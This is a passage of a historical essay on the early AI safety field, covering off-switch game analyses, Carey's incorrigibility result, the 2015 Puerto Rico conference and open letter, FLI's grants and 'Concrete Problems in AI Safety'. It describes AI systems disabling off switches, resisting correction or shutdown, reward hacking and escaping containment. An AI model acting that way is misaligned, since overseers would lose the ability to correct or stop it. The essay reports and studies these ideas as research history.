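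A robot has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. In the example, deferring is better than switching off only if 6 − 14e is above zero, which means e must be below 3/7, or about 43 percent. If the human erred more often than that, the robot would switch itself off, which is no cause for worry. The danger comes from a more confident robot. If it put the chance of a good action at 0.9, acting at once would have an expected value of 7 and deferring 9 − 11e, so it would bypass any human who erred more than 2 times in 11, or about 18 percent of the time. A robot certain that the action was worth +10 would bypass anyone who ever made a mistake.

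Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model of error, in which people are more likely to go wrong when little is at stake. They also let the action's value follow a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is then

Δ = σ² × (the human's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot).

"Responsiveness" is how much more likely the human is, on average, to allow an action as its value rises. The robot has more reason to defer when it is unsure and the human is discerning, and less when it already has a strong opinion and she often overrules it.

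Making a robot as unsure as possible would make it less useful, because it couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted produced less value for its owner. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for anyone hoping to apply the method to very capable machines.

### When the human or the model is wrong

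"The Off-Switch Game" also raises the problem of irrational humans. It gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not show the child a big red off switch, because it knows roughly what it ought to do and the child can't judge whether it is doing it. This is a problem for AI risk because a superintelligence might regard every adult as the car regards the toddler. If it were also confident about what people want, it would have a reason, under the paper's model, to disable the switch.

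Later authors built on this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem in the standard theory of games with hidden information, because a robot can't always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot information about her preferences. In that model, a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch, but a robot facing a less rational one leaves it alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, since the robot in the example with e above 3/7 is quite unsure about the action and still doesn't defer.

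Ryan Carey, whose work MIRI supported, made a more damaging objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which considers what happens if the programmers make a mistake. His robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human values. In one case out of ten, a sign error in the code turns the potential loss into a gain. The robot then calculates that the risky action is better whatever the human values, so her orders can't change what it does. As a result, she loses 50 in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since she can never gain more than 2 in a game, she loses on average however she plays.

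Carey then gave the human a shutdown button, and the faulty robot ignored it. The robot was uncertain only about questions its programmers had thought of, and the sign error wasn't one of them. When he hard-coded the robot to obey the button, the human could order the safe action, shut down any robot that went wrong and average 0.9 a game. This stopped working once the robot had a way to avoid the button.

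He concluded that the theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown button". People want an off switch for when everything else has failed, including the robot's model of what they value, but the proofs assume that this model is sound. Critch and Krueger made the same point more briefly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), writing that a machine may still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward function is wrongly specified.

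Russell's group answered parts of this. In the off-switch paper, they had already warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, and had named misspecified models as a subject for future work. They also conceded that in their model the human was the robot's only source of information about the goal. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Russell, found a much faster way to solve the cooperative game. This let them drop the assumption that the human is rational and tackle larger problems. In their solutions, the human taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching.

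That is a real reply about irrational humans, but it doesn't answer Carey, because a robot with a sign error would misread good teaching too. Researchers were still finding limits in 2026, when *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proved that observation alone can leave a robot unsure between two goals, however reliably the human acts. If someone would fill a kettle in exactly the same way for tea or coffee, the robot can't tell which she wants by watching her.

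### *Human Compatible* and the older school

In 2019 Russell presented the programme to general readers in *Human Compatible*. He proposed that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. He compared humanity to people who receive an email from a superior alien civilisation saying it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and who send back an out-of-office reply.

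Russell used a story from nuclear physics to answer people who thought superintelligence was too distant to matter. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, gave a speech dismissing talk of releasing the atom's energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilárd read a report of the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told Aventine that AI might be another five or ten such ideas away from machines that people could not control, and that nobody could say when those ideas would come.

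Outside computer science, Russell's credentials worked as the movement had hoped. The physicist Sean Carroll remarked in his introduction to Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* that even he had the textbook on his shelf. The credentials carried less weight with the researchers who were about to matter most, those working on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. David Krueger, who had entered the field to work on deep learning, later recalled that his colleagues dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher, short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning.

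This is one man's recollection of his own circle, and the label was unfair to Russell's work. Inverse reinforcement learning is machine learning, and Abbeel, Russell's co-author on both papers about uncertain robots, also worked at OpenAI. But there was a difference of outlook. Russell told Aventine that people were over-interpreting the success of neural networks, and mentioned image-recognition systems that did just as well when shown only a picture's border. His proposed solution also required a robot to track probabilities over possible human values, and Carey had pointed out that nobody could do this for every possible world and set of values. A young deep-learning researcher could reasonably doubt that Russell's solution would ever apply to the systems he was training.

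Such a researcher could also consult other authorities. Neural networks had won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and journalists wanted to hear from the field's best-known figures, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. According to Krueger, all three played down the danger, though Hinton and Bengio later changed their minds.

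## January 2015: the Puerto Rico conference and its open letter

Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Russell signed an open letter about AI research in January 2015, as did the president of AAAI and the three founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought a year earlier. The letter came out of a conference that FLI had held in Puerto Rico the week before. FLI was less than a year old and its president, Max Tegmark, was a physicist, but it had obtained the signatures of many of the best-known people in AI, which MIRI had not managed in fourteen years.

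### A conference run by outsiders

In *Life 3.0*, his book on the future of AI, Tegmark (2017) described how this came about. He founded FLI in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, who took an hour to decide to donate up to $100,000 a year. Chita-Tegmark insisted on a name as different as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". About thirty people came to the first meeting, on 15 March, and broadly agreed that their first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream.

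They began with the press. Russell's April 2014 article with Hawking, Wilczek and Tegmark was their idea, and Tegmark recruited Russell for it before the two had met. The *New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned it down, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog, where it set off months of coverage. But the publicity did little to settle the matter among AI researchers. Tegmark thought that many of them saw talk of risk as scaremongering, and that many he knew to be worried kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmist technophobes.

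FLI responded with a conference meant to move the subject "from worrying to working". Researchers would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start at once. This avoided the question they were least likely to agree on. Someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years and someone who expects it in 200 won't agree over a weekend on how worried to be, but both may think a better way to check software is worth having.

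Distinguished researchers had little reason to attend a meeting organised by strangers on a controversial subject. FLI therefore held it at a beach resort in January, and Tallinn's money made attendance free. The organisers gave it the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tegmark phoned many researchers so that enough would agree to come to attract the rest.

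The most important step, in his view, was teaming up with Russell, who made it possible to recruit other leaders of the field as organisers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of 11. Besides Russell, it included his co-author Peter Norvig of Google; Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence; Murray Shanahan of Imperial College; and DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who would thus help set the safety agenda for their own industry. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman were also members. They had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which had advised telling the public how unlikely loss of control was. Only Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson came from outside AI, and no member came from MIRI or Bostrom's institute.

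FLI also kept journalists out. In autumn 2014 Elon Musk had talked about space for an hour at MIT, then answered a student's question about AI with a remark about "summoning the demon". Most outlets reported only the remark. Tegmark concluded that the press made its money from disagreement, while he wanted to bring out what people agreed on. He also imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants from revealing who said what. Researchers may well have wanted the protection. A commenter on *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, a Less Wrong discussion of the letter, remembered asking Bengio at a 2014 conference what he thought about the ethics of machine learning, and being asked in reply whether they were a reporter.

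The rule made it harder to find out later what happened in the discussions. Nearly everything public about them comes from people who had organised the meeting or hoped it would succeed.

### Three days in San Juan

In FLI's review of its year, *2015*, Conn (2015) put attendance at about 80, and the caption to the group photograph lists 79 names. The conference proper began on Saturday 3 January with overview talks on law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI and, from Russell, the long-term future. After a break until mid-afternoon for lunch, the beach and small discussions, participants spent three hours on jobs and economic growth.

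On Sunday morning Hassabis and others discussed how and when anyone might create human-level AI. The four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was the first to cover what would happen after that, including whether machines would have goals. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and Musk ended the session by announcing a large donation for safety research. The conference ended on Monday after a morning on law and ethics.

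Tegmark didn't explain the order, but it suited his purpose. By the time the participants reached the most contentious subject, they had spent two days together and discussed human-level AI as an engineering problem. The organisers didn't hide where the programme was going, since Russell had talked about the long-term future on the first morning. When he mentioned the belief that only Luddites who knew little about AI were worried, the audience laughed loudly.

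The attendees were also more varied than at Asilomar in 2009, where the Singularity Institute had no representative. Yudkowsky sat on the intelligence-explosion panel with Legg and Shanahan. Luke Muehlhauser, Katja Grace and Nate Soares of MIRI also attended, as did economists, lawyers and a general counsel from Google.

The attendees did not all agree. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, passionately defended what Tegmark calls digital utopianism, the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let it be free. A poll asked the AI researchers present when human-level AI would become at least 50% likely. Their median answer was 2055, but some guessed hundreds of years or more.

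### The wording of the letter

FLI published the letter on 11 January. According to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell, Tegmark and the institute's Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts of the letter and of a longer document on research priorities. FLI had collected ideas for the longer document before the conference. Participants revised it there, and the organisers passed the letter round for signature.

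In the four-paragraph letter, Russell and colleagues describe recent successes such as speech recognition and driverless vehicles, and claim a "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. They write that the benefits could be huge, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, so it is important to study how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The signatories recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They call this research important and timely, and say that some of it can begin today.

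The open letter does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction", and Tegmark later remarked that "pitfalls" was its most alarmist word. Its demand that AI should do what people want is as strong as anything a MIRI researcher could ask for, but people expect the same of ordinary software, and it would be hard to find an AI researcher who wanted the opposite.

The letter was just as accommodating about history, presenting the AAAI panel as a forerunner motivated by the same wish to increase AI's benefit to society. That was partly fair, because the panel had favoured research on understanding and verifying complex systems. But it also allowed Horvitz and Selman to sign without retracting their report's scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

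Tegmark's later summary was bolder than the letter's text. He wrote that its gist was to redefine the goal of AI as beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence. The signatories came close to this when they observed that the field had mostly developed techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". But they asked only for an expansion of research, so a researcher working on neutral techniques could sign and carry on as before.

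### Four questions about robust AI

The priorities document, which *AI Magazine* printed as an article in its winter 2015 issue, has much more to disagree with. Russell and colleagues start with short-term topics, the first of which is economics. They ask which jobs machines will take over and in what order, and what governments might do for people who lose their work. Law and ethics come next. In one of their examples, self-driving cars halve the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, but the manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits and get no thanks for the lives saved. The third topic is computer science, which they divide into four parts.

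Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, which the paper sums up as the question "Did I build the system right?" One success was seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a specification to prevent crashes and unsafe operations. AI is harder to verify. The designer of a self-driving car knows only part of the world it will drive in, and the car may learn from data as well as follow fixed instructions. Statistical theory offers guarantees about learning systems, but most of these hold only under unrealistic conditions and even then require prohibitive amounts of data.

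Validity concerns a different question, "Did I build the right system?" A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is flawless, the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is not what people wanted. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. This satisfies ψ, but the owner wanted a clean floor. No proof could have revealed the error, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against. The hospital's scheduling program has the same fault.

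Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating a system. The paper mentions Heartbleed, a software bug made public in 2014 that let attackers read the memory of supposedly secure web servers. Russell and colleagues thought that hardware and software with built-in protections could remove many such weaknesses, but never all of them, because a proof of security holds only if its assumptions are true.

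Control deals with the question that remains after the other precautions have failed: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" For example, the designers of a car that drives itself most of the time have to decide when it should return control to the driver and how the driver can take over safely.

These are ordinary engineering problems, and a researcher could work on any of them without having an opinion about superintelligence. The paper's long-term section applies the same four headings to machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and it presents much of MIRI's programme in the vocabulary of computer science.

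Under verification, for example, the paper discusses systems that rewrite or improve themselves. To prove its successor safe, a machine has to trust reasoning at least as powerful as its own, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way of justifying that trust. The passage on validity covers the difficulty of writing down human values and the danger that a very capable system will seize control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. It mentions Russell's inverse reinforcement learning as one possible remedy. For security, the paper suggests studying "containers" for untrustworthy systems, an academic version of the box that Yudkowsky had twice talked his way out of. The bibliography includes at least six MIRI technical reports from 2014. Muehlhauser had wanted academics to read the institute's work, and it was now cited in the magazine of the field's main society.

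### Where superintelligence comes in

The argument for AI risk is in the last part, on long-term control. Russell and colleagues repeat, almost unchanged, Omohundro's argument that a system may resist being shut down, and add that it may also try to acquire resources, which are useful for almost any goal. But they describe the results as "problematic" and "undesired consequences", so a reader new to the subject might not realise that anyone had human extinction in mind.

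Russell and colleagues discuss superintelligence in the last topic before the conclusion. They write that past and current projects have highlighted research on "superintelligent machines" or an intelligence explosion as "potentially valuable" for keeping control in the long term, but they do not themselves say that superintelligence is likely or dangerous. They then quote two of those projects. The AAAI panel reported "overall skepticism". The quotation from Horvitz's century-long study at Stanford is the paper's clearest statement of the danger. It describes superintelligences that escape human control and "threaten humanity", and then immediately asks whether such outcomes are possible.

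To justify working on the long-term problems now, the paper compares the research to home insurance. People insure a house although it probably won't burn down, and likewise a non-negligible probability is enough to justify spending a modest sum on research. Even a researcher who gives human-level AI a one in fifty chance can accept this argument. But a homeowner insures against a fire, whereas the probability in the paper is that AI researchers will succeed in building machines that surpass people. A researcher could think success very likely and still see nothing to insure against, as Sutton apparently did. The comparison works only if success might also go badly, and the paper never estimates how likely that is. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark applied the same comparison to the risks themselves, which avoids this problem but requires the reader to accept a stronger premise.

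In their conclusion, Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest" the charge that their agenda is "anti-AI". They wanted to add to research without restraining it. Tegmark similarly said in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* that he was advocating faster safety research, not slower AI research. FLI's position has since changed a great deal. In 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

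### Seventy signatures, then thousands

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which had helped to support the conference, announced the letter on the day it came out. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatories and described most of them as AI scientists or AI safety researchers. The order of names suited a strategy of persuading experts first. Russell is first, followed by the presidents of the main AI societies and the DeepMind founders. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are 11th to 13th, Musk is 37th, Bostrom 45th and Yudkowsky 48th. The order follows academic and commercial rank so closely that somebody at FLI probably arranged it, although *AI Magazine* reported that the names appeared in the order people had signed.

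According to Conn, "essentially everyone" at the conference had signed the open letter by the end; Tegmark wrote "almost everyone". Sutton, the economist Robin Hanson and Andrew McAfee of MIT were on the programme but are missing from the list of earliest signatories in *AI Magazine*, though they may have signed later. Four famous signatories, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Oren Etzioni, are absent from the group photograph, so they had probably not heard the talks and were persuaded to sign by something else.

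The press meanwhile reported a more frightening letter than the one FLI had written. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed coverage by 13 outlets, from the BBC to *Industry Week*. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* had a calm headline, but underneath it the magazine wrote that the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". Gizmodo, whose own writer had signed, presented it as a warning. Tegmark remembered one headline about Musk and Hawking hoping to prevent a "Robot Uprising", and pictures of murderous terminators. The coverage helped to bring in signatures quickly:

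| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | over 70 | CSER |
| A few days later | hundreds | Gizmodo |
| Soon after publication | more than 1,000 | CIO |
| Probably before 22 January 2015 | more than 5,000 | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Before *AI Magazine*'s winter 2015 issue | nearly 7,000 | Editor's note to Russell and colleagues |
| By 2017 | over 8,000 | Tegmark |
| September 2026 | 11,251 | FLI's web page for the letter by Russell and colleagues |

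The institute's notice reporting 5,000 signatures is undated. It probably appeared before about 22 January, when Musk's grants programme opened to applicants, because the institute's staff were still waiting for details of the programme. If so, the letter gained its first 5,000 signatures in under two weeks and took more than a decade to gain roughly 6,000 more.

These totals are weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers, because anyone could sign. Volunteers checked the names and removed "HAL 9000", "Skynet" and other jokes, but the genuine signatories included filmmakers, health-care professionals, artists and futurists as well as computer scientists. The first 70 names mattered far more for respectability than the next 11,000. On Less Wrong, one reader wondered whether the site's members should hold back from signing, to avoid looking like "a giant LW puppy jumping up and down" just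 as serious people were paying attention. Another thought they would go unnoticed among the other signatories.

### What the signatories had agreed to

Signatories agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, and that useful work could begin at once. The letter cited the priorities document for "many examples" of such work, so signing did not commit anyone to every item in that document. The letter did not state that superintelligence was possible, give a probability of catastrophe or a date for human-level AI, or call for regulation or a slowdown.

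Some of the researchers made it clear that they were not worried about superintelligence. Selman, who had helped organise the conference and spoken in its session on the intelligence explosion, told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria journalists were spreading and to raise near-term concerns. The magazine's example of such a concern was a mortgage company whose software breaks privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, the magazine's article, added that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence existed but were an extreme minority.

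Selman's view was closer to Russell's than this suggests, and by July Selman was advising MIRI. According to Popular Science, he feared faulty or over-eager algorithms, not rebellious ones, and pointed out that people often give such systems fairly high-level goals. Russell did not expect a rebellion either. He feared a machine that pursued the wrong goal too well, and the mortgage software is a small example of that. They differed mainly over how capable such a machine might become and how soon people needed to prepare for it.

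Russell and Etzioni disagreed more deeply, although Etzioni's name is 15th on the letter. In 2016, Etzioni polled fellows of AAAI on when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied, a response rate of 41 percent. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, and a quarter answered "never". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had not addressed the reason for the influence of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which they said was its argument and not its survey data. Both Russell and Etzioni could consistently stand by the letter because it did not address the question that divided them.

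Even people who worried about superintelligence presented the letter mildly. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) as executive director of CSER, which existed to study threats to human survival, but he devoted most of the article to jobs, legal liability, autonomous weapons and opaque software. He discussed human-level AI near the end, reassuring readers that it was at least decades and possibly centuries away, and that the way to prepare was to work on today's challenges. In an earlier version, which the Cambridge research centre CRASSH posted in the week of the letter's release, he called human-level AI potentially the most "transformative" invention in history. The version on FLI's site, dated 1 February, has "transformative and potentially risky". He may have added the words for a more sympathetic audience, or simply on reflection.

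Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, called the conference the "turning point" in MIRI's review of the year in July 2015. By his count, fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment in the summer of 2014. He had arrived in Puerto Rico prepared for objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He expected some people to look back on the meeting as the birthplace of the field.

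Soares expected objections to the claim that superintelligence is a serious risk, but he found consensus on a weaker claim, that there are many challenges ahead, which Sutton and the 2009 AAAI panel could also have accepted. He was writing the day before MIRI's summer fundraiser began, when donors would naturally want to hear of a breakthrough. But he was at the conference and could judge the mood, which the letter can't convey, and people may have been franker about superintelligence in private than in print. His impression can't be checked against a count, because the conference poll that Tegmark reported was about when human-level AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

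The conference had a clearer effect on what researchers could safely say. Tegmark observed that many participants became comfortable with the subject once they realised how many of their peers were interested. After the letter, he added, critics could not easily dismiss people concerned about AI safety as ignorant without saying the same of the leading researchers who had signed it. The signatures gave this protection whether or not the signatories feared extinction. They may have meant different things by "pitfalls", but a doubtful supervisor was unlikely to ask about that when a doctoral student who wanted to work on verification or off switches could show a letter signed by Hinton, Norvig and the president of AAAI.

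## 2015–2016: grants, workshops and technical papers

Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million, the first large sum for the research that the open letter had recommended. CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January and expected most of it to go to technical work on AI. Musk pointed to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and said he was committing the money because he agreed with them. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, likewise credited the gift to the widespread agreement behind the letter.

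Musk hadn't needed much persuading, though this account treats his donation as a sign that the plan to win funding through researchers was working. He had made his remark about the demon the previous autumn, was already an adviser to CSER, and had promised the donation before the letter came out. The researchers probably gave him a respectable way to spend money on a worry he already had.

### Three hundred applications

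The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited proposals from 22 January, in a call that was blunter than the letter by Russell and colleagues. *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) repeated Russell's warning from Beijing that success in AI might be the last event in human history. FLI gave priority to research that would keep AI robust and beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Research on near-term problems also qualified if it was likely to be an important first step, and as a rule of thumb any project to make AI more robust or beneficial was eligible. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because FLI wanted to attract people from other areas.

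By the end of March the Future of Life Institute (2015) had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals. On 1 July FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 winners, about one in eight applicants. FLI's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. FLI kept $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

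The winners included Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI; Manuela Veloso, a past president; and Francesca Rossi, the president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. But the largest grant went to Nick Bostrom, who had been worried about superintelligence for years. It gave him $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total, for a joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* that the centre would focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI. Most other grants were far smaller. The examples below come from the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, its page on Russell's grant (*Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*), and MIRI (2016).

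| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | Research centre on AI strategy and policy |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Systems that learn what people value |
| MIRI | $250,000 over three years | Mathematical foundations of alignment |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | Workshops on control of autonomous machines |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | $111,757 | Rationality training for AI researchers |
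| Moshe Vardi, Rice | $69,000 | A summit on AI and jobs |
| AI Impacts | $49,310 | Forecasting |

The projects don't divide cleanly into near-term and long-term work. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned toy models of a machine with no incentive to resist its programmers' corrections. Seth Baum wanted to map the ways people might build a superintelligence, using fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how a system could fail. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed to calculate how safety researchers should divide their effort between long-term and near-term problems. Vardi's summit, by contrast, was about employment, and Heather Roff studied human control of weapons.

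Many of the computer scientists were somewhere in between. Dietterich wanted to build systems that could cope with "unknown unknowns", features of the world that their designers had not anticipated. Such a system would rule out actions that might be unsafe, choose the most useful of the rest, and ask people for help when necessary. This would be as valuable in a self-driving car as in a superintelligence. Owain Evans worked on inferring what people want from their behaviour even when they procrastinate or act on impulse, which Russell's early version of inverse reinforcement learning could not handle.

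Peter Asaro's project on legal liability would cover machines as they "supersede current capabilities", a phrase from FLI's call. The shared wording suggests that an existing line of research might have to change little to qualify, though applicants often borrow a funder's language and liability for autonomous machines is a real problem.

### A funder changes its mind

Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and contributed $1,186,000 to FLI's grant round. MIRI received one of the grants. Karnofsky, who now helped run Open Philanthropy, had advised donors in 2012 not to give to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had since joined Open Philanthropy's staff.

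Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the funder added money to FLI's call for proposals. Its staff regarded the call as the first explicit attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and so as a rare chance to help a field at its beginning. Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, which would have left several promising proposals without money. The extra grant was partly meant to keep the goodwill of academics who had only just become interested, since a talented researcher whose strong proposal failed might feel that applying had been a waste of time and never return to the subject.

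Open Philanthropy took part in the selection rather than leaving it entirely to professors. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy was pleased that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety organisations.

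The process also put some academics off. FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing because the money hardly justified the work. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this partly explained why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. That was a serious gap for a programme meant to win over AI researchers, because deep learning was taking over the field and its practitioners were the ones Krueger had heard dismiss Russell as old-fashioned.

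### What the grants produced

The grants began in September 2015, and the longest ran until August 2018. About halfway through, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the results. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, little more than one per project, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or merely taken part in. But the projects were cheap, many with budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

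Daniel Dewey, who had helped draft the open letter and administer the grants, by then led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. He thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It would probably not have wanted to fund the six projects on policy and strategy. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These people would quite likely have done similar work anyway.

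These were rough impressions, since staff had not examined the projects in depth. Dewey and his employer had also helped to create the programme they were judging, which makes their criticism more telling than their praise. They had become more worried that researchers would describe a project as relevant to AI safety but carry on with work they would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy avoided naming projects, so it is impossible to tell how common this was. Relabelled research doesn't solve any new problem, but it can still make a subject look respectable by bringing more professors and papers under the heading of safety.

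The grants and the letter may have had more influence through other funders. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted Russell, partly because of the letter, and Russell pressed for language like FLI's in one of the NSF's calls for proposals. This was quick progress, since FLI had told applicants in 2015 that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for the NSF's. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over government research agencies than it had expected.

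### A place on the conference programme

Researchers also needed somewhere to present their work. Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences because they publish many of the field's main papers. A new subject usually enters a conference through a workshop, since the organisers need to convince only the workshop committee and a few dozen interested people.

AAAI held its first workshop on ethics and safety in January 2015, a few weeks after Puerto Rico. Nate Soares gave a talk there, and MIRI had a paper, *Corrigibility*, co-written by Yudkowsky, on how to design a machine that doesn't resist correction. According to Conn, Russell spoke to about 500 people at the same AAAI conference about the long-term future of AI.

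MIRI returned to the AAAI workshop in 2016 with three more papers, including one that tried to state Omohundro's argument about dangerous subsidiary goals mathematically. Later that year the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. They examined how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruptions. The paper appeared in the conference's main proceedings, which were a better test of academic acceptance than a workshop.

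The machine-learning conferences, where deep-learning researchers published, were more cautious. In July 2015 FLI had a booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning. That December it helped organise a symposium at Neural Information Processing Systems called "Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning", which included a panel on long-term research priorities. In June 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, and others ran a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning with support from the FLI grants. Like the Puerto Rico conference, it had an unalarming title, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild".

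### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

Steinhardt also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out the same month. Of his five co-authors, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group; John Schulman was at OpenAI and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei had reviewed proposals for FLI's grant round, and Christiano and Steinhardt had won grants in it. None of the six was as eminent as Russell, but they worked on the methods that younger researchers were using, at places where many of those researchers wanted to work.

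Amodei and colleagues used an office-cleaning robot as an example. They described five problems and sorted them by where the designer's plan goes wrong.

In two of them, the designer has given the robot the wrong objective. The first is *negative side effects*. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way because its objective doesn't mention vases. A designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone. Penalising any change to the room would protect the vase, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing things. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the result of the robot's plan with what would happen if it stood still, so that the penalty covers only changes the robot causes.

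The other is *reward hacking*, in which the robot finds a way to score well without doing the job. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can turn off its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes, like the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Even a simple system can do this. The paper mentions an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit for keeping time and instead produced a radio, which picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

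A designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, which is the problem of *scalable oversight*. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a mobile phone that somebody has dropped. Its owner could judge every decision correctly, but then the robot would save her little time. It therefore has to learn from a few careful judgments and many signs that are easy to collect but unreliable, such as whether she complains.

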